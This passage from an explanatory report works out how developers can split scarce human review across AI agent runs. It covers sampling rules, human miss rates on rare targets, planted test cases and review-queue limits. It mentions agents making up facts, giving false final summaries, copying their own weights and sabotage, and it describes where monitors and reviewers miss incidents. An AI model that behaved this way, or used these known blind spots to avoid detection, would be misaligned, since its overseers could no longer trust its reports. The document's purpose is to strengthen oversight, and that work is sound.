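This rule is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. In the example, N × S is about 2,236 for sensitive systems, 9,171 for ordinary coding and 12,124 for routine tasks, for a total of about 23,530. Sensitive systems therefore get 2,236/23,530 of the budget, or 9,500 readings. That is about 9.5% of the budget, more than nine times their share of the trajectories.

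| How the reader divides 100,000 readings | Sensitive | Ordinary | Routine | Incidents found | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive systems only | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 50 | No estimate |
| Plain random sample | 1,000 | 29,000 | 70,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Neyman allocation | 9,500 | 39,000 | 51,500 | 5 | 74 |
| Half to sensitive systems, Neyman for the rest | 50,000 | 21,500 | 28,500 | 25 | 95 |

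Even the best estimate is poor, at 100 incidents give or take 74, because it relies on about five finds, and each find among the routine tasks counts as 136 incidents. Still, a plain random sample would need 1.8 times as many readings to match it. The split in the last row is an attractive compromise. It estimates the total slightly better than a plain random sample and catches 25 times as many incidents.

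### When the assumed rates are wrong

Neyman allocation requires the incident rates in advance, but the developer is reading trajectories partly to estimate those rates. Moderate errors do little harm because the formula uses the square root of each rate. If the developer underestimates the incident rate in routine tasks by a factor of four, the standard error rises only from 74 to 78. If it underestimates the rate by a factor of 100, it reads only 9,600 routine trajectories and the standard error rises to 129, which is worse than for a plain random sample. If it assumes the rate is zero, it reads no routine trajectories and can never discover the mistake.

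The danger is greater for a developer that only wants to catch incidents. Suppose a new kind of incident appears in routine tasks and raises the number there from 21 to 2,100 a week. A reader that looks only at sensitive systems would still find 50 incidents a week. If it moved 10,000 of its readings to routine tasks, it would find five fewer of those 50 incidents but have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the new ones in the first week.

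The same reasoning applies if the developer groups trajectories by monitor score. Any incidents the monitor can't recognise will be in the low-scoring group, so that group is worth reviewing even though the monitor's scores make it look like the worst place to spend time.

One way to protect against false confidence is to use the highest rate that past readings allow instead of the best guess. If all 50,000 routine trajectories read so far were clean, the rule of three puts that limit at 3 in 50,000. Neyman allocation would then give routine tasks about 83% of the budget at first, and less as clean readings accumulated.

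### Severity and reading time

Some incidents matter more than others, and some trajectories take longer to read. For catching incidents, the developer can rank each flag by

probability that it is real × severity ÷ hours needed to read it

A flag that takes an hour to review and has a 90% chance of being a minor incident (severity 1) scores 0.9. A flag that takes two hours to review and has a 20% chance of being an incident ten times as severe scores 1.0, so it should be reviewed first.

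To estimate total harm, the number of trajectories read in each group should be proportional to severity × N × S ÷ √(reading time). Suppose an incident on a sensitive system is ten times as harmful as any other, and trajectories from those systems take four times as long to read. A budget equal to 100,000 ordinary readings should then cover about 16,900 trajectories from sensitive systems, 13,900 from ordinary coding and 18,400 from routine tasks. Sensitive systems now take up 68% of the reading time, up from 9.5%.

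### Learning the rates while reviewing

Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, apply a version of this rule to people checking AI predictions. An AI model predicts the answers to many questions, and people supply some real answers to correct it. What counts as the variance of each question is the variation in people's answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's prediction. If the AI tracks people closely, a question needs few human answers. The number it should get is proportional to

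√(importance × remaining variance ÷ cost of an answer)

The method estimates the variances as it spends the budget. It collects each new answer for the question where, on an optimistic estimate from the data so far, another answer would reduce the error most per unit of budget. This optimism keeps the method from abandoning questions with few answers too early, because those questions are the most uncertain.

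In a simulation with 2,000 human answers, the method's error measure was 3.4% above the best possible, compared with 36.4% for an equal division. The method matched the accuracy of an equal division with up to 22.7% fewer answers in simulations, but only 4.5% fewer in a real survey of 68 questions. The gain was larger when importance, cost and difficulty all varied, with errors up to 40% lower.

Groups of agent runs differ far more than survey questions do, so the possible gain is larger. In the three-group example, the incident rates differ by a factor of more than 160. But the variances are also much harder to estimate, because a clean transcript provides very little information about an incident that happens once in 300,000 runs, while every survey answer helps to estimate a variance. At 50 reviews a week, a fixed minimum for each group is more practical than an algorithm for estimating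 the rates.

A developer can also start with the reliability it needs and work out how much review that requires. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues did this in *READY or Not* (2026) for 16 agent systems that audited patients' medical records, using 750 cases. They looked for the rule that would reach a target reliability while sending the fewest cases to a person, then tested it on cases they had held back. Two systems had almost the same accuracy when working alone, 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. The amount of review an agent needs therefore depends on its accuracy and also on how easily its mistakes can be told apart from its correct answers. Likewise, the amount of review needed with a monitor depends on how well its scores separate bad actions from the rest.

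In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) suggest sampling some transcripts at random and choosing others deliberately, such as those with scores just above or below a threshold, or successful runs that took suspiciously few steps. They also recommend sampling rare but critical categories at a higher rate, and sometimes reading only the few turns around a suspicious moment. Reading only those turns saves a lot of time, but it would miss a false claim in the agent's final summary.

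### People miss what they rarely see

Real reviewers miss things, and they miss a larger share when there is little to find. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. They found about 93% of the targets when the prevalence (the share of images containing a target) was 50%, but about 70% when it was 1%, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*.

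Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service. They spread them over nine months so that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

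The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew the second reading was an experiment. If anything, that should have made them less careful, since no patient's treatment depended on it.

Reviewers may also be more likely to miss the rarer kinds of target. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from a mobile game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The underlying study, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, used millions of trials and found that detection fell roughly in line with the logarithm of an item's frequency. A reviewer who often sees deleted files could therefore still miss the year's only case of an agent copying its own weights.

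Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "nothing there", by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not change reliably. The estimated shift may be too large, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Inattention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

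These experiments all used images, so applying their results to transcripts is an inference. If it holds, a second automated stage shows reviewers more real incidents and probably also makes them more willing to recognise one. A reviewer who sees only unflagged runs will expect to find nothing, so the developer should mix those runs with flagged ones and hide which is which.

### Errors in agent traces are hard to see

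People also miss errors in agents' work when errors are common. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants used the agent to compare the cost of annual passes with daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and made one up, and only three participants noticed.

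In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. Two thirds of the answers were wrong. Participants recognized only 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

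The researchers then built an interface around the checklist, with links to the relevant steps. Participants found errors in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but their accuracy hardly changed, going from 73% to 77%. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident about it (4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6).

With 12 people in each study, the exact percentages are very uncertain, and a wrong ticket price is a different kind of problem from sabotage. Still, the results suggest that developers should judge a review tool by testing whether reviewers catch known incidents with it, rather than by reviewers' speed or confidence.

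### Testing reviewers with planted cases

Airports test their X-ray screeners continuously in this way. Threat image projection adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of passengers' bags, and tells screeners as soon as they correctly detect one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the projected threats. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

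The 88% detection rate may not hold for real threats, because some projected images look unrealistic. Screeners who rated 600 of them judged 34% to have a visible flaw or to show something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray, but 8% of those projected onto bags. Planted transcripts could have the same weakness, so a developer should build each one from a real run in which the harmful action fits the task.

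Planted cases may also keep reviewers alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters, with extra trials mixed in that contained a target. In one experiment, this raised detection of the real targets from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no noticeable increase in false alarms. But when all the planted targets were of one kind, people got no better at finding the other kind. Eye tracking showed that the planted targets drew people's attention towards things that looked like them. A developer that plants only cases of deleted files may therefore train its reviewers to look for those and not for other problems.

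Feedback helps if it comes at the right time. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item worsens the bias towards "nothing there", presumably because it mostly confirms that nothing was there. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on planted cases, which makes targets seem more common, and they recommend feedback especially for cases people miss.

The evidence for planted cases is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that, of seven remedies tried in earlier work, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did no better than having two people screen every image.

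When unread flags are waiting, however, a second reading of one flag takes time that could go to a first reading of another. Suppose each reader independently misses 30% of incidents. A second reading of a flag with a 60% chance of being real has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 13%, of finding an incident that the first reader missed. A first reading of a new flag with a 37% chance of being real has a probability of 0.37 × 0.7, or 26%, of finding an incident. The developer should therefore read new flags first and save second readings for the most severe cases.

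The developer should test its reviewers by putting planted cases directly into the review queue, because most cases planted at the start of the pipeline never reach a person. It also needs to stop the resulting false alarms from spreading. Evans and colleagues waited until a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report before revealing that the case was planted. A developer could likewise reveal a planted case when a reviewer escalates it, before anyone shuts down a project.

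### When the queue should slow the agents down

In the running example, the second automated stage sends reviewers 172 flags a week, and they read 50. The backlog grows by 122 a week and reaches about 6,300 in a year. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways multi-agent systems can fail.

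Delays become a problem even before a queue overflows. If flags arrive at random and reading times vary in a similar way, standard queueing theory gives the average time from a flag's arrival to the end of its review:

average time = 1 ÷ (reviews per week − flags per week)

With 50 reviews a week, the delay is 0.7 days for 40 flags a week, 1.4 days for 45 and a full week for 49. At 50 or more flags a week, the delay grows without limit. A team that must respond quickly therefore needs spare capacity, which can look wasteful in a quiet week.

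A collider's readout simply loses events when it is too busy. A developer has another option, which is to hold back new agent runs until reviewers catch up. Doing this for every flag would be very costly, since the developer would have to cut agent activity by about 70% to bring 172 flags down to 50. It makes more sense for flags that suggest severe harm in progress. For these, the developer can set a limit:

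unread urgent flags allowed = reviews per day × longest acceptable delay in days

If reviewers can read ten urgent flags a day and none should wait longer than a day, at most ten can be waiting at once. When an eleventh arrives, the developer starts no new runs with the permissions involved, such as access to sensitive systems, but lets other agents continue. If one fault sets off thousands of similar flags, staff should pause its source and read a sample of the flags.

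A limit like this gives staff a reason to dismiss flags quickly so that the agents can restart. Staff could then wrongly dismiss more flags, as happened with flags on Anthropic's training environments. Planted cases would show whether reviewers become less careful as the queue approaches its limit.

### A weekly plan for 50 reviews

The following plan is only an illustration. It assumes that 60% of the 50 highest-ranked flags are real and that all reviews take the same amount of time.

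| What reviewers read | Reviews a week | Real incidents expected | What a year of these reviews provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked flags | 35 | 21 | Most of the incidents caught |
| Random flags from the rest of the queue | 5 | 2 | The share of those flags that are real, to within about 6 percentage points |
| Anomalies, one from each of the three groups | 3 | Unknown, probably close to 0 | A chance to find kinds of incident that nobody has described |
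| Random unflagged runs | 4 | Almost 0 | An upper limit of 1.4% on any problem that never appears |
| Planted cases | 3 | – | The share of planted incidents that reviewers recognise, to within about 5 points |

About 23 real incidents would reach a reviewer each week. If all 50 reviews went to top-ranked flags, 30 would, so the other four uses reduce the total by about seven a week. That is a large loss, but without those uses the developer couldn't tell whether its ranking works, whether its reviewers recognise what they read, or whether something common is going wrong in unflagged runs.

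The developer should shuffle all 50 items and hide where each came from. Reviewers would then see a single set in which about half the items contain a real or planted incident, a proportion similar to that in the sitting where radiologists missed 12% of cancers instead of 30%. This would most improve the review of unflagged runs and anomalies, which reviewers would otherwise expect to be harmless. The anomalies come from separate groups because a single ranking would probably favour the longest and most complicated runs.

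Four unflagged runs a week are far too few to measure how many serious incidents the pipeline misses, but a more expensive AI model could read many more runs. At the earlier assumed price of ten cents a run, it could read 100,000 runs a week for $10,000, with the runs divided among groups by Neyman allocation. The three-group example assumed a perfect reader, and this model would be far from perfect, so people would have to check the worst cases it found, using some of the reviews set aside for unflagged runs.

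The developer should change the plan as results come in. If randomly chosen flags are real problems as often as the top-ranked ones, the ranking adds nothing and needs repair. If reviewers start to miss planted cases, they may need fewer items or more time for each. In an emergency, the developer can use nearly all the reviews on urgent flags for a week or two, but should still review at least one or two random unflagged runs in case something else is also going wrong.
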